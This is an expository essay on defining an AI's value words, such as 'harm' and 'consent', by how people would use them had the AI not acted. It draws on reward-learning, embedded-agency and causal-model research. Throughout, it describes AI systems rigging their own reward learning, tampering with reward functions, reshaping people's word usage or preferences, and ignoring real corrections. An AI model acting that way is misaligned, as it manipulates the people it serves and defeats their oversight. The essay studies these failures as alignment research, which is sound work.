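# Defining an AI's Value Words by What People Would Mean Had the AI Not Acted

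## What it means to define a value word by how people would use it without the AI

An AI system whose goal is written in ordinary language cannot follow instructions such as "prevent harm" or "never proceed without consent" until something settles what counts as harm and consent. A *value word* is a word in an AI's goal, such as "harm" or "consent", whose meaning the AI is to take from people. The word's *anchor* is the fact that settles its meaning. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, one candidate for the anchor is a counterfactual: a value word means whatever people would have meant by it had the AI not acted.

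The appeal of this definition comes from the philosophy of language and work on manipulation. Its difficulties come from decision theory, the theory of rational choice, because the definition depends on what people would mean if the AI itself had not acted.

### Why leave the meaning to people

If a designer wrote down a fixed definition today, it would preserve today's mistakes. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas, contains a well-known objection of this kind, that if the ancient Greeks had fixed the goals of a superintelligence, they would have told it to optimise for glorious deaths in battle.

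People mostly use words without having their own definitions of them. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred only to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Burge imagined a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The patient is mistaken, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. But if doctors and dictionaries had used "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, the same patient, with the same body and sensations, would have had a different belief. If a community's usage can determine what a patient's words mean, a designer may hope that it can also determine what an AI's words mean.

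The AI's case differs slightly from the patient's. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics (2024)* distinguishes two kinds of deference. In semantic deference, a stipulation makes deferring part of the word's meaning. For example, anyone can stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek, without knowing Greek. In metasemantic deference, a speaker's relation to a community makes the word mean what it means there, and nobody knows whether that relation can hold between people and machines. An anchor is a stipulation, so a designer can use one without settling whether a machine can belong to a human speech community. But a stipulation contains a description, and if "how people would have used the word had the AI not acted" picks out nothing, the value word means nothing, however well the AI predicts people.

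### Why deference gives the AI a reason to change usage

Suppose "harm" is defined as whatever people mean by the word at the time, and an AI scores well when it causes no harm. The AI can then raise its score either by behaving better or by getting people to apply the word to fewer things.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models how an AI can change people's preferences, rather than their use of words. In the model, a person's cognitive state, written θ, includes everything that affects how they evaluate events, and the AI's actions can change it. For example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first conspiracy video −100, but once converted he scores each further one +100. An AI that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time has a positive total by the third video and never stops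 showing them. Similarly, an AI could accept one low score for loosening the public's use of "consent", then get a high score for every later act that the looser use permits.

Machines already affect how people talk, even without such a motive. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tracked words that ChatGPT overuses through hundreds of thousands of hours of unscripted podcast talk. In months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above their estimate of what it would have been without the release. It later fell to 15 per cent below the estimate, as the word became a known sign of machine prose. In a separate experiment with 496 people, a chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup", during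 a picture-guessing game. After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures without the chatbot, using its word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. Both findings concern which words people choose, and neither shows a change in what a word like "harm" means. Still, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, compare a language to a codebook that its speakers maintain together, and they count language models among its current maintainers. An AI that defers to people's usage of "harm" while helping to shape that usage has a stake in what the word covers, unlike the experts in Putnam's elm example, who had no stake in where the line between elms and beeches fell.

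Defining a value word by how people used it on launch day would remove the AI's motive to change their usage, but the definition would then have the Greeks' problem of not following changes people later make for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues use "lock-in" for the corresponding fault in an AI that serves a person's initial preferences. Such an AI keeps serving those preferences after the person has changed their mind for good reasons, and may even push the person back toward them.

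### Why "had the AI not acted" looks like a cure

What the designer wants is usage that can develop, but not at the AI's hands. Carroll and colleagues write down an objective with just this shape, which they call "natural shifts". It needs the notion of a *policy*, the full rule that says what an agent does after each possible history of observations. They assume an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI always does nothing; more generally, a *default policy* is any fixed, non-optimised behaviour, such as silence, staying off or a set routine, that stands in for "not acting". The AI then looks for the policy π that achieves

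$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here R_θ is the score that a person in state θ gives to what happens at time t, when the AI takes action a_t and the world moves from state s_t to s_{t+1}. Its weight is the probability that the person would have been in state θ at that time had the AI followed the inaction policy. Because this weight does not depend on the AI's actual policy π, the AI is scored by the standards Bob would have had if it had not acted, and it gains nothing by converting him. If θ is replaced with "what people mean by 'harm'", the formula becomes the counterfactual definition of a value word.

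This kind of definition protects the standard of judgement from the AI's influence, but it doesn't protect the people themselves. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and would dislike the life if he had it. Left alone, he would go on longing. An AI that serves the desires he would have had without it therefore pushes him into poetry, and he is miserable. Similarly, an AI that defines "harm" by how people would have used the word without it may still change how people talk, if doing so counts as good by that meaning.

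The definition also excludes any improvement in usage that the AI might have brought about, and it relies on the world without the AI going tolerably well. Arbital's entry on extrapolated volition warns against settling what is right by asking what people will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI affects the answer, and partly because a civilisation without the AI might have ruined its own judgement by then, for instance by clumsily altering its members' brains.

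These objections concern the usage that the counterfactual would produce, and they depend on the assumption that it would produce one. The simplest illustration of the fix, an envelope holding the reward that somebody would have written down had the agent been left switched off, depends on the same assumption. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also assumed this in 2016 when he sketched the idea for words.

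### Counterfactual do-what-I-mean

In Armstrong's short proposal, which he called "counterfactual do-what-I-mean", an AI is given a goal in natural language, such as "increase human happiness". The AI must follow the meaning that a pure learning algorithm would have arrived at, rather than work out the meaning itself. A pure learning algorithm only learns and has no goal of its own to advance. Armstrong thought this safer than having an AI work out a goal while already maximising it, a situation that he, Leike and colleagues later studied formally in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020).

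He listed the weak points himself. The learning algorithm has to learn well, and it must not alter people's understanding of the words or conclude that the simplest interpretation is always right. People also do not yet know what "happiness" means in situations far from ordinary life, so the algorithm would have to extrapolate beyond what they could teach it.

One reader wanted to separate the problem of defining "what we mean" precisely, ideally as a mathematical expression, from the problem of building an AI that estimates the value of that expression. A rival approach already based the definition on idealised reflection. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines a goal through the output of a hypothetical person with enormous time and computing power. Christiano considered this the first precise goal that would not obviously end terribly, but not an adequate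 solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition takes a similar approach, in which the AI does what people would want if they knew what it knows, thought as fast as it thinks and understood themselves better. Armstrong answered that his idea resembled Christiano's but did not need such an ideal set-up. The reader then asked whether the hope was that a learner's conclusions in a situation that never happens are easier to reason about than what people would decide after thinking for a very long time, but the exchange ends without an answer.

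How people would use a word in a year without the AI is plausibly easier to predict than what they would conclude after idealised reflection. Such a year contains the same people, speaking the same language, on mostly ordinary days, and there is plenty of evidence about years like it, whereas nobody has ever observed a person who has reflected for a million years. It is less clear that usage without the AI is easier to define. A designer can describe idealised reflection as a closed computation that starts from a fixed snapshot of a person and receives nothing from the AI, but a definition based on usage without the AI has to refer to the AI, because it supposes that the AI does not act. Even the closed computation may not keep out the AI's influence. One worry about Christiano's scheme was that a hypothetical person who reasons about the AI's choices could let those choices affect the answer.

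### Alexei and Emmy

Whether that supposition makes sense depends on whether the AI is outside the world it acts on or part of it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and able to reason about her own workings. Her choice of action is itself a fact about her environment.

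Alexei is a *dualistic agent*, one modelled as separate from its world, so that the world is a function of its actions. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, part of the world she reasons about. Alexei can apply the counterfactual anchor easily by giving the function a blank controller input and reading off what the characters say. The formula from Carroll and colleagues works for the same reason. Their model gives the next state of the world and of the person for every action the AI might take, including "do nothing", so π_noop is a valid input. They acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. A chatbot that goes silent, one that nobody ever switched on and one that repeats a stock apology would lead to different public conversations. Yakura and colleagues were also in Alexei's position. They studied ChatGPT from outside and imagined that a company had decided not to release it, which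 could have happened.

An AI that is a deterministic program and can read its own code is in Emmy's position. Call the program A and the history of observations it has received h. A deterministic program returns exactly one output for a given input, so A(h) has one value, just as 7 × 8 does. Suppose that value is "send the message". Then the statement "A(h) = none" is mathematically false, and nothing that happens in the world could make it true. Anyone with the source code and enough time can prove that it is false by running the program. If "had the AI not acted" is read as a claim about what the program computes, it supposes that a mathematical fact is different from what it is.

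The usual tools for hypotheticals fail at this point. In classical logic a false statement implies everything, so "if A(h) = none, then 'harm' means bodily injury" is provable, and so is "if A(h) = none, then 'harm' means any disappointment at all". Probability fares no better. The probability that people use the word in sense X, given that the AI does nothing, is

$$P(X \mid \text{none}) = \frac{P(X \text{ and none})}{P(\text{none})},$$

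and an AI that is certain it will send the message has to divide zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant make the same observation about any agent that knows its own behaviour and wants to evaluate the actions it will not take. The trouble can infect choices as well as definitions: in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that searches for proofs about its options can talk itself into taking the smaller of two banknotes. A "what if" whose supposition contradicts a mathematical fact is a *logical counterfactual*, and Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not cover such cases.

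There are several ways to avoid the contradiction. An AI that has not finished deliberating does not know the value of A(h), so it can give "none" a positive probability. But then the meaning of "harm" depends on the AI's temporary ignorance and may shift as it thinks longer, which is a flaw in a definition meant to hold that meaning fixed. A designer could instead add a random draw to the program, so that "none" sometimes really is the output, or suppose a power cut, which silences the machine without changing the mathematics. These suppositions are coherent but not equivalent. People might talk differently in the week of an outage than in a week when the machine was working normally and had nothing to send.

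### "If it did not" and "if it had not"

English has two ways of supposing that the AI did nothing, and they can give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) includes the standard illustration, a pair of sentences about President Kennedy's assassination. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was killed can safely say, "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a much bolder claim, and it is false if Oswald acted alone and had no backup. The first sentence is an indicative conditional, in which we keep what we know about the outcome and work out what else must be true. The second is a subjunctive or counterfactual conditional, in which we change the event and work out what would have happened afterward.

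Suppose an AI publishes a guide to the word "consent" exactly when it finds that people have begun to use the word loosely, counting silence as consent. An observer who does not know whether the AI has published can correctly infer that if it did not publish, people use the word strictly. But if usage was in fact loose and the guide came out, people would have kept using the word loosely had the AI not published. Defining "consent" by what people mean if the AI did not publish therefore gives the strict meaning, while defining it by what they would mean if the AI had not published gives the loose one.

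The definition of a value word is meant in the "had not" sense. Grammar supports this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an indicative sounds wrong once the speaker has denied its "if" part, while a subjunctive can survive the denial, and an AI that knows it acts has in effect denied the "if" part. But using the subjunctive does not tell an AI how to compute the answer, and neither does putting the clause into symbols. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* begins with an AI that picks the action a with the highest expected utility given "do(a)", then asks what "do(a)" means and proposes delegating that question to the AI. Delegation is more worrying with a value word because the "what if" is part of the definition of the goal, so an AI free to choose how to read it would be choosing its own goal.

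### Three readings

Decision theory offers three ways to read the clause "had the AI not acted". On the *causal reading*, we intervene to set the AI's action to "none", keep everything the action did not cause as it was, and look at how people would then use the word. On the *evidential reading*, we condition on the AI not acting, and let everything correlated with its inaction change too. On the *logical reading*, we suppose that the AI's program returns "none", and change everything that depends on what the program computes, including other people's predictions of it.

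Even without the counterfactual, people mean different things by the same word. Xie and Alanwar cite work that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among a hundred people. A definition that gave the AI the actual range of human usage, disagreements included, would still work. But the words "had the AI not acted" must first single out a body of usage. Different readings of those words may all lead to the same usage, or each may lead to a different one, so that the designer has to choose between them. The supposition may also have so little content that there is no usage for the AI to find.

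## The envelope: a reward that would have been written had the agent been left off

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with an envelope. Suppose designers tell a new agent to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote on a note in the envelope an hour ago. The agent can open the envelope or look for other evidence of what the note says, but it can't change what was written. If the designers instead tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself and choose a reward that is easy to earn. The remedy is a counterfactual instruction to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if the designers had not turned the agent on. The agent can still put in its own note, but doing so gains it nothing, because that note isn't evidence of what somebody else would have written.

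The three instructions correspond to defining a value word by what people meant by it on launch day, what they mean by it now, and what they would mean by it had the AI not acted. The envelope is useful because the paper expresses it mathematically, which lets readers see what the counterfactual instruction assumes.

### How an agent can rig what it learns

The paper concerns agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. An environment μ gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action, given the history so far. A reward function R assigns a score to each complete history. A learning process ρ gives P(R | h, ρ), the probability that R is the right goal given the complete history h. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it has a prior ξ that assigns a probability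 to each candidate environment.

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function, R_B, gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's, R_D, gives 1, because the example assumes that banking is easier to score on. The four possible environments are μ_BB, μ_BD, μ_DB and μ_DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's.

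If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is *unriggable* if, after any history so far $h_m$, the reward function that the agent should expect to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. In symbols, the sum

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

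must not depend on π. An agent with a riggable process may even act against every goal it could have. If asking the mother costs a point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Yet by the banker's scoring and by the doctor's scoring alike, asking the father would have been a point better.

Now suppose the child thinks that all four environments are equally likely. Either parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", so the child cannot push the odds and the process is unriggable. But in μ_BD the choice of parent still decides the career, so the child isn't finding out a fact that was there beforehand. A process is *uninfluenceable* if there is such a fact. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, so that all the agent learns is which environment it is in:

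$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

No such rule exists for this child. When the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of R_B while μ_BB and μ_BD both remain possible, so η would have to assign R_B in μ_BD. When the father says "doctor", the child becomes certain of R_D while μ_BD and μ_DD remain possible, so η would also have to assign R_D in μ_BD. If the child instead knows that the parents agree, only μ_BB and μ_DD are possible, and asking either parent reveals which environment is real, so the process is uninfluenceable.

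The difference matters because an agent can exploit a process that is merely unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent whose colour is decided by a coin toss and which is rewarded if its own colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. White and Black each still have a probability of one half of being the colour whose win is rewarded, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is far easier than winning. An AI could similarly leave the probability of each meaning of "harm" unchanged, but arrange for the strict meaning to apply only where it is easy to satisfy.

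In a later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong argues that processes that are unriggable but influenceable are also fragile. If the child finds the mother's diary before asking anyone, the odds for her answer shift while the odds for the father's do not, and the child can rig the result again. Armstrong contrasts this with a case where a ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own opinion. The child hears each answer with the same probability as before, but finding the ghost's diary would shift the odds for both parents together, because the same fact determines both answers.

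### Putting a default policy into the formula

Most ways of learning from people are riggable, since the agent's actions affect what people tell it. The envelope suggests a general repair. Take any learning process ρ, choose a default policy π, and define

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

The factor P(h | π, μ) is the probability that history h would have occurred if the agent had followed the default policy π in environment μ. We compute it by multiplying the probabilities that π gives to each action and μ gives to each observation in the history. The factor P(R | h, ρ) is the probability that the original learning process ρ would have given to reward R after that history. The sum averages these probabilities over all the histories that could have occurred under the default policy, weighted by how likely each one was.

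The agent's actual policy does not appear in the formula. The agent can act as it likes, and it uses its observations to work out which environment it is in. It then looks up the reward function that η_π assigns to that environment, so the process is uninfluenceable by construction.

Suppose the child's default policy is "ask the mother". In μ_BD this policy leads to one history, in which the mother says "banker", so η_π assigns R_B. It also assigns R_B in μ_BB, and R_D in μ_DB and μ_DD. The right career is therefore the one the mother would name. A child who asks the father learns about the right career only to the extent that his answer is evidence of hers. If the default is "ask the father", η_π instead assigns R_D in μ_BD and R_B in μ_DB.

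We can define a value word this way by letting ρ map a record of how people talk to a meaning and letting π be silence. But the definition then depends on other words. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that even "asking a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent", which they leave outside the paper's scope. To define "harm", a designer would have to specify in the AI's terms who counts as people, what counts as using a word and what counts as the AI being silent. The designer would also have to get most of this right beforehand, because Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

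### A test on twelve squares

The paper includes an early toy demonstration in which a robot moves around a four-by-three grid. The father is one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The researchers trained each robot with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. They repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. A standard robot took its goal from whichever parent it asked first, while a counterfactual robot used η_π with the default policy "go to the mother".

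When the robots knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual robot went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The standard robot scored 9.5 because it walked to the mother first. It already knew her answer, but banking would become its goal only when it heard her say it.

When both parents would say "doctor", the counterfactual robot fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The standard robot avoided asking and took the money instead. Until it heard an answer, its goal was an even mixture of the two careers, and under that mixture the money scored 4.9 after the penalty for the turn. Under the doctor reward, taking the money scored −0.1.

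When all four environments were equally likely, the counterfactual robot walked to the mother and earned an average reward of 5.0. The standard robot asked the father, who was nearer, and averaged 5.2 by its own measure. Its true average was 2.45, because the researchers counted the mother's answer as correct and the parents disagreed half the time.

The first two comparisons are more convincing than the third. In the first, the detour wastes 0.4 by either career's scoring, and in the second both parents agree, so the standard robot does badly by any sensible measure. In the third, the gap between 5.0 and 2.45 depends on treating the mother as right. If the father's answer had counted as correct, the standard robot would have scored its full 5.2, and a robot that followed the mother would have averaged 2.25. The experiment illustrates the definitions more than it tests them, because there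 are only 36 possible situations and anyone can work out the best scores by hand.

In another set-up, the parents always agreed. Both robots asked the father and averaged 5.2. The counterfactual robot's goal was still whatever the mother would say, but it never went to her, because it could learn her answer from the father's.

### The default policy decides the meaning

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, had already used a default policy to fix the meaning of a condition in a robot's goal. Their robot works at the door of a concert and later at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and a guest looks the right age two times out of three. At the door, the robot can give a guest an "18 and over" wristband, refuse to give one, or check the guest's ID. One time in a hundred, a human then checks the guest and corrects any mistake. The robot loses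 a point for each ID check it makes and each correction the human makes. At the bar, it gains a point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses a point for serving a guest without one.

The best policy for this robot is to give every guest a wristband, which earns 0.99 points per guest. Giving wristbands only to guests who looked like adults would earn about 0.50. The wristband is supposed to mark whom the robot may serve, but the robot itself hands out the wristbands, much as an AI might loosen the word "consent" and then rely on the looser use.

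Armstrong and O'Rourke replace the condition "the guest has a wristband" with "the guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked ID". Under that default, every adult would get a wristband and no minor would, so the condition comes to mean that the guest is an adult. Following the default would lose a point per guest on average, but the robot never has to follow it. It now gives wristbands and drinks to the guests it believes are adults. The default doesn't help it tell who is an adult, though. It still judges mostly by looks, so about a third of the guests who look like adults to it are minors.

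Other defaults give the same condition quite different meanings, as the probabilities in their model imply:

| Default policy at the door | Chance an adult would have a wristband | Chance a minor would have one | What the robot does at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check ID | 100% | 0% | Serves guests it believes are adults |
| Never give a wristband | 1% | 0% | Serves nobody |
| Always give a wristband | 100% | 99% | Serves everybody |

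The robot cannot influence the condition in any of these cases, but only one of them gives the meaning the venue wanted. The table leaves out the case where the robot is switched off because the model has no entry for a missing robot. If nobody took the robot's place, no guest would have a wristband, but if the venue hired a careful doorman instead, the condition would again mean "adult".

The same choice arises with a chatbot and the word "consent". If the default is to recite a dictionary definition, the anchor includes any effect the recitation would have had on usage. People might have spent the year talking to a rival company's chatbot if the default is that nobody switched this one on. A default of asking nothing can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. On the grid, asking neither parent would permanently fix the robot's goal as an even mixture of the two careers, and the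 robot would go for the money whatever its parents thought.

Armstrong warns in *Reward function learning*, a post on the same formalism, that an uninfluenceable learning process isn't necessarily good. "Ask the adult" is uninfluenceable, but so are "ask the adult and do the opposite", "ask the infant" and a goal that never changes. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that a policy counterfactual does not help where people need actual control over the agent, because it follows what would have happened under the default. For those cases they offer a method that ties the reward to the rare guests whom a human really checks.

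Even a fixed default can leave the meaning open when chance is involved. Suppose the default is "always give a wristband", and a human has just checked a minor's ID and removed the wristband. If the model treats the human check as a fresh draw each time, there is a 99 per cent chance that this guest would have had a wristband under the default, and the robot serves the minor. If the model instead treats this guest as bound to be checked all along, the guest would not have had one, and the robot refuses. Both models give the same probabilities for everything the robot can observe.

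*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) proves that a designer can always move chance into the starting state in this way, for any finite number of turns, but someone still has to decide whether to do it. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that a similar choice changes what causal decision theory recommends, and left open how a modeller should make it. Twin networks, a tool from causal modelling, at least make the choice explicit.

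### When the environment contains the agent's code

The formula for η_π is well defined because π and μ are separate inputs, so we can replace the agent's real policy with silence and leave μ unchanged. This separation is the dualistic assumption, which Everitt and colleagues describe as the agent influencing its environment only through its actions, and the environment having no other information about the agent. The grid satisfies this assumption because the mother's answer does not depend on the robot's program.

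Demski and Garrabrant write that an embedded agent's environment is not of type "function". If μ describes the whole world, including the computer that runs the agent's deterministic program A, then μ already determines what the agent does. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call such an object a universe, because it gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. Let λ be a universe in which A sends a message. The default history begins with the action "none", which has probability zero under λ, so working out how people would then use "harm" again means dividing zero by zero.

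Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two operations. Combining a policy with an environment to get probabilities for whole histories always works. Extracting an environment from such probabilities works only if every history has a positive probability. The counterfactual definition needs an environment in which to insert the default policy. If we have only λ, we must first extract that environment, and the extraction fails on the histories that the default policy would produce.

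The usual repair is to make sure that no action has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", which an agent has if it gives some weight to a universe where everything happens at random. This removes the division by zero, but it can make the anchor meaningless. Suppose an AI gives probability 0.999 to the true universe, in which it sends the message, and 0.001 to a universe of pure noise. When it conditions on "none", the true universe is ruled out because it gave that action no chance, and the noise gets all the weight. "Harm" then means whatever a random string of observations suggests. With a richer set of hypotheses, the answer would come from universes that contain a different program that stays silent, and the AI's prior over such programs would determine how people talk there.

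Everitt and colleagues impose the same condition and openly accept a mismatch between the agent's real policy, which is deterministic, and its model, which gives every action some chance. That may be harmless in planning, where the agent needs only a workable estimate for each option. It is harder to accept in a definition, because the value word would take its meaning from the part of the model known to be false.

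Every learning process also counts as uninfluenceable if the universe is deterministic, even one in which the agent writes its own note and puts it in the envelope. A deterministic universe produces exactly one complete history, so we can define η for each universe as whatever ρ concludes from that history. The equation for uninfluenceable learning then holds for every history that can occur. The reward depends only on facts about the universe, but those facts include what the agent writes. Meulemans and colleagues point out that changing an embedded agent's planning method or its prior also changes the true universe, whereas a dualistic agent's environment stays the same.

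A designer could try to restore the separation by describing the world with a gap where the agent's output goes, but it is unclear how much to remove. If the world contains a second copy of the agent, or a person who has studied its code and predicted its output, filling the gap with "none" leaves the copy and the prediction unchanged, although both depend on what the agent computes. Everitt and colleagues concede that their causal graphs ignore the logical link between an agent and an opponent that runs the same source code.

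The envelope's original wording, "had we not turned you on", avoids the contradiction in the same way as supposing a power cut, because it leaves what the program computes unchanged. The formula instead supposes that the agent is running but follows a different policy. For an embedded agent, supposing that the switch stayed off is more coherent, but it needs more detail. The designers might have left the machine off because they found a fault, ran out of money or foresaw the message it would send, and people might have talked differently in each case. We need a causal model that includes the switch to suppose only that it stayed off, with the designers' reasons and everything else before it unchanged.

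## The twin world: cutting the agent's action out of a causal model

The standard tool for a supposition about the switch is the *structural causal model*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It records which events depend on which. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) defines such a model as having background variables, whose values are given with some probability, and other variables, each with an equation that sets its value from the values of its causes. Each equation runs only from causes to effect, so changing an effect doesn't change its causes.

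Take the AI from earlier that publishes a guide to "consent" exactly when people have begun to use the word loosely. Let L be 1 if usage had already loosened and 0 if it had not. Let G be 1 if the AI publishes the guide, and W be 1 if people use the word loosely afterward. L is a background fact, and the other two variables have equations:

$$G := L, \qquad W := L\,(1-G).$$

Suppose the guide came out. Pearl's method works out in three steps how people would have used the word if it hadn't. First we infer the background facts from what happened. G is 1, so L is 1. Then we intervene by replacing G's equation with G = 0. Finally we recompute the rest, which gives W = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so people would have used "consent" loosely. The evidential reading gives the strict meaning because it skips the intervention.

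The intervention also avoids dividing zero by zero, because it removes the equation that stopped L = 1 and G = 0 from occurring together.

### An agent that serves its twin's goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) builds this method into an agent's goal. The paper studies agents that can gain reward by interfering with the process that rewards them. A computer holds a reward function, which people may update while the agent runs, so an ordinary agent has a reason to influence the updates.

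Their counterfactual agent relies on a *twin network*, a causal diagram with two copies of the world that share the same background facts. In the actual copy the agent acts as it likes. In the twin copy a default policy, which they write as π^safe, chooses the actions. The agent maximises

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\, \tilde\Theta_t),$$

where S_t is the state of the actual world at time t, and the reward function Θ̃_t is the one the computer would have held by then in the twin world. If we put the meaning of "harm" in place of the reward function, the AI has to avoid doing harm in the actual world, by the meaning that people have in the twin world.

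Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. One number sets the reward for each rock in the area, and another sets the reward for each diamond. Both can be +1 or −1, and at first they wrongly reward rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. If it steps on a number's square, that number flips. An ordinary agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. The counterfactual agent has learned how the user makes corrections. Its safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, and it predicts that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

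The safe policy in this example is not inaction. If the agent had stood still, it would never have reached the user, nobody would have corrected the numbers, and the twin world's reward function would reward rocks. Defining a value word by what people would have meant "had the AI not acted" carries the same risk when people would notice their mistakes only by dealing with the AI.

According to Everitt and colleagues' Claim 5, the agent can still gain only information from influencing the real reward function. In the diagram, every causal path from a real update to the agent's reward runs through the agent's later actions. An update can therefore help the agent only by giving it more information about the update that people would have made in the twin world.

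The claim depends on three assumptions: the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world, it carries no information about how the world will develop, and the reward at each moment depends only on the state of the world. These assumptions are plausible for a number in a computer's memory but much less plausible for the meaning of a word. What people mean by "consent" affects the contracts they sign and the rules they write. An AI that is trying to get a certain contract signed may therefore have a reason to change how people use the word, even though its own standard would not change.

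Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that wants information may pressure people for it, for instance by forcibly interrogating the user. The agent may also ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy. This second problem is serious for value words, because people often refine a word when something new happens to them. If an AI invents a new kind of surveillance, for example, people may object that it counts as harm. Nobody in the twin world would have reason to make that correction, because the AI invented nothing there. A designer could ask how people in the twin world would judge the invention if somebody described it to them, but that adds a second supposition to the one that the AI did not act.

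As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that plans as though its current learning process will stay in place. Such an agent has no reason to stop people from replacing the process with one that outputs the current reward function. This gives people back their control, but if they replace the process, the reward is no longer anchored to what they would have meant had the agent not acted.

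### Where to cut

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent freely selects its actions, so their diagram leaves out the program that selects them. For an embedded agent, we can add the program as part of a causal chain: a person presses the switch, the machine runs program A on history h, the program returns an output, the output causes a message to be sent, and people read the message. We can cut the chain at any link, and each cut produces a different twin world.

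If we cut at the message, the program still returns "send the message", but nothing leaves the machine, as could happen if somebody unplugged a cable. The machine's logs would still record the attempt, and a second copy of the program elsewhere would still send its own message. Over a year, the engineers in this twin world would surely notice that their AI was broken.

A cut at the output is ambiguous, because the output variable can stand for two things. If it stands for the voltage in a circuit, the cut supposes a hardware fault, much like the unplugged cable. If it stands for A(h), the value the program mathematically returns, the cut breaks the rules for building causal models. Beckers requires that every combination of values make empirical sense, which rules out logical relations between variables. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, likewise requires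 that every combination be possible. A model with separate variables for the program's code, h and A(h) violates both requirements, because the code and h together determine A(h). We can delete an equation that describes a mechanism, since mechanisms can fail, but no failure would change the value of A(h). Supposing a different value for A(h) therefore requires the logical reading.

We could also cut at the program and suppose that the machine was running different code that never sends anything. But this replaces the AI with another program, which the designer has to choose.

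Cutting at the switch doesn't require us to suppose anything impossible about a program. The twin world only requires that a person leave the switch alone. As in the envelope's original wording, A(h) is still "send the message", but the machine never computes it. If the aim is only to avoid the logical contradiction, this is the best place to cut.

A causal counterfactual intervenes on the switch and leaves everything before it unchanged, so the engineers still have a sound machine and still intend to start it. The engineers might object that they would have left the AI off only if they had found a fault, so if it had stayed off, there would have been a fault. This reasoning *backtracks*, which means it changes what came before the supposed event. Gallow discusses a similar exchange about someone standing on a tall building with no net below. A friend says that if she jumped, she would die.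 She replies that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net. Her reply backtracks because it changes what was in place before the jump.

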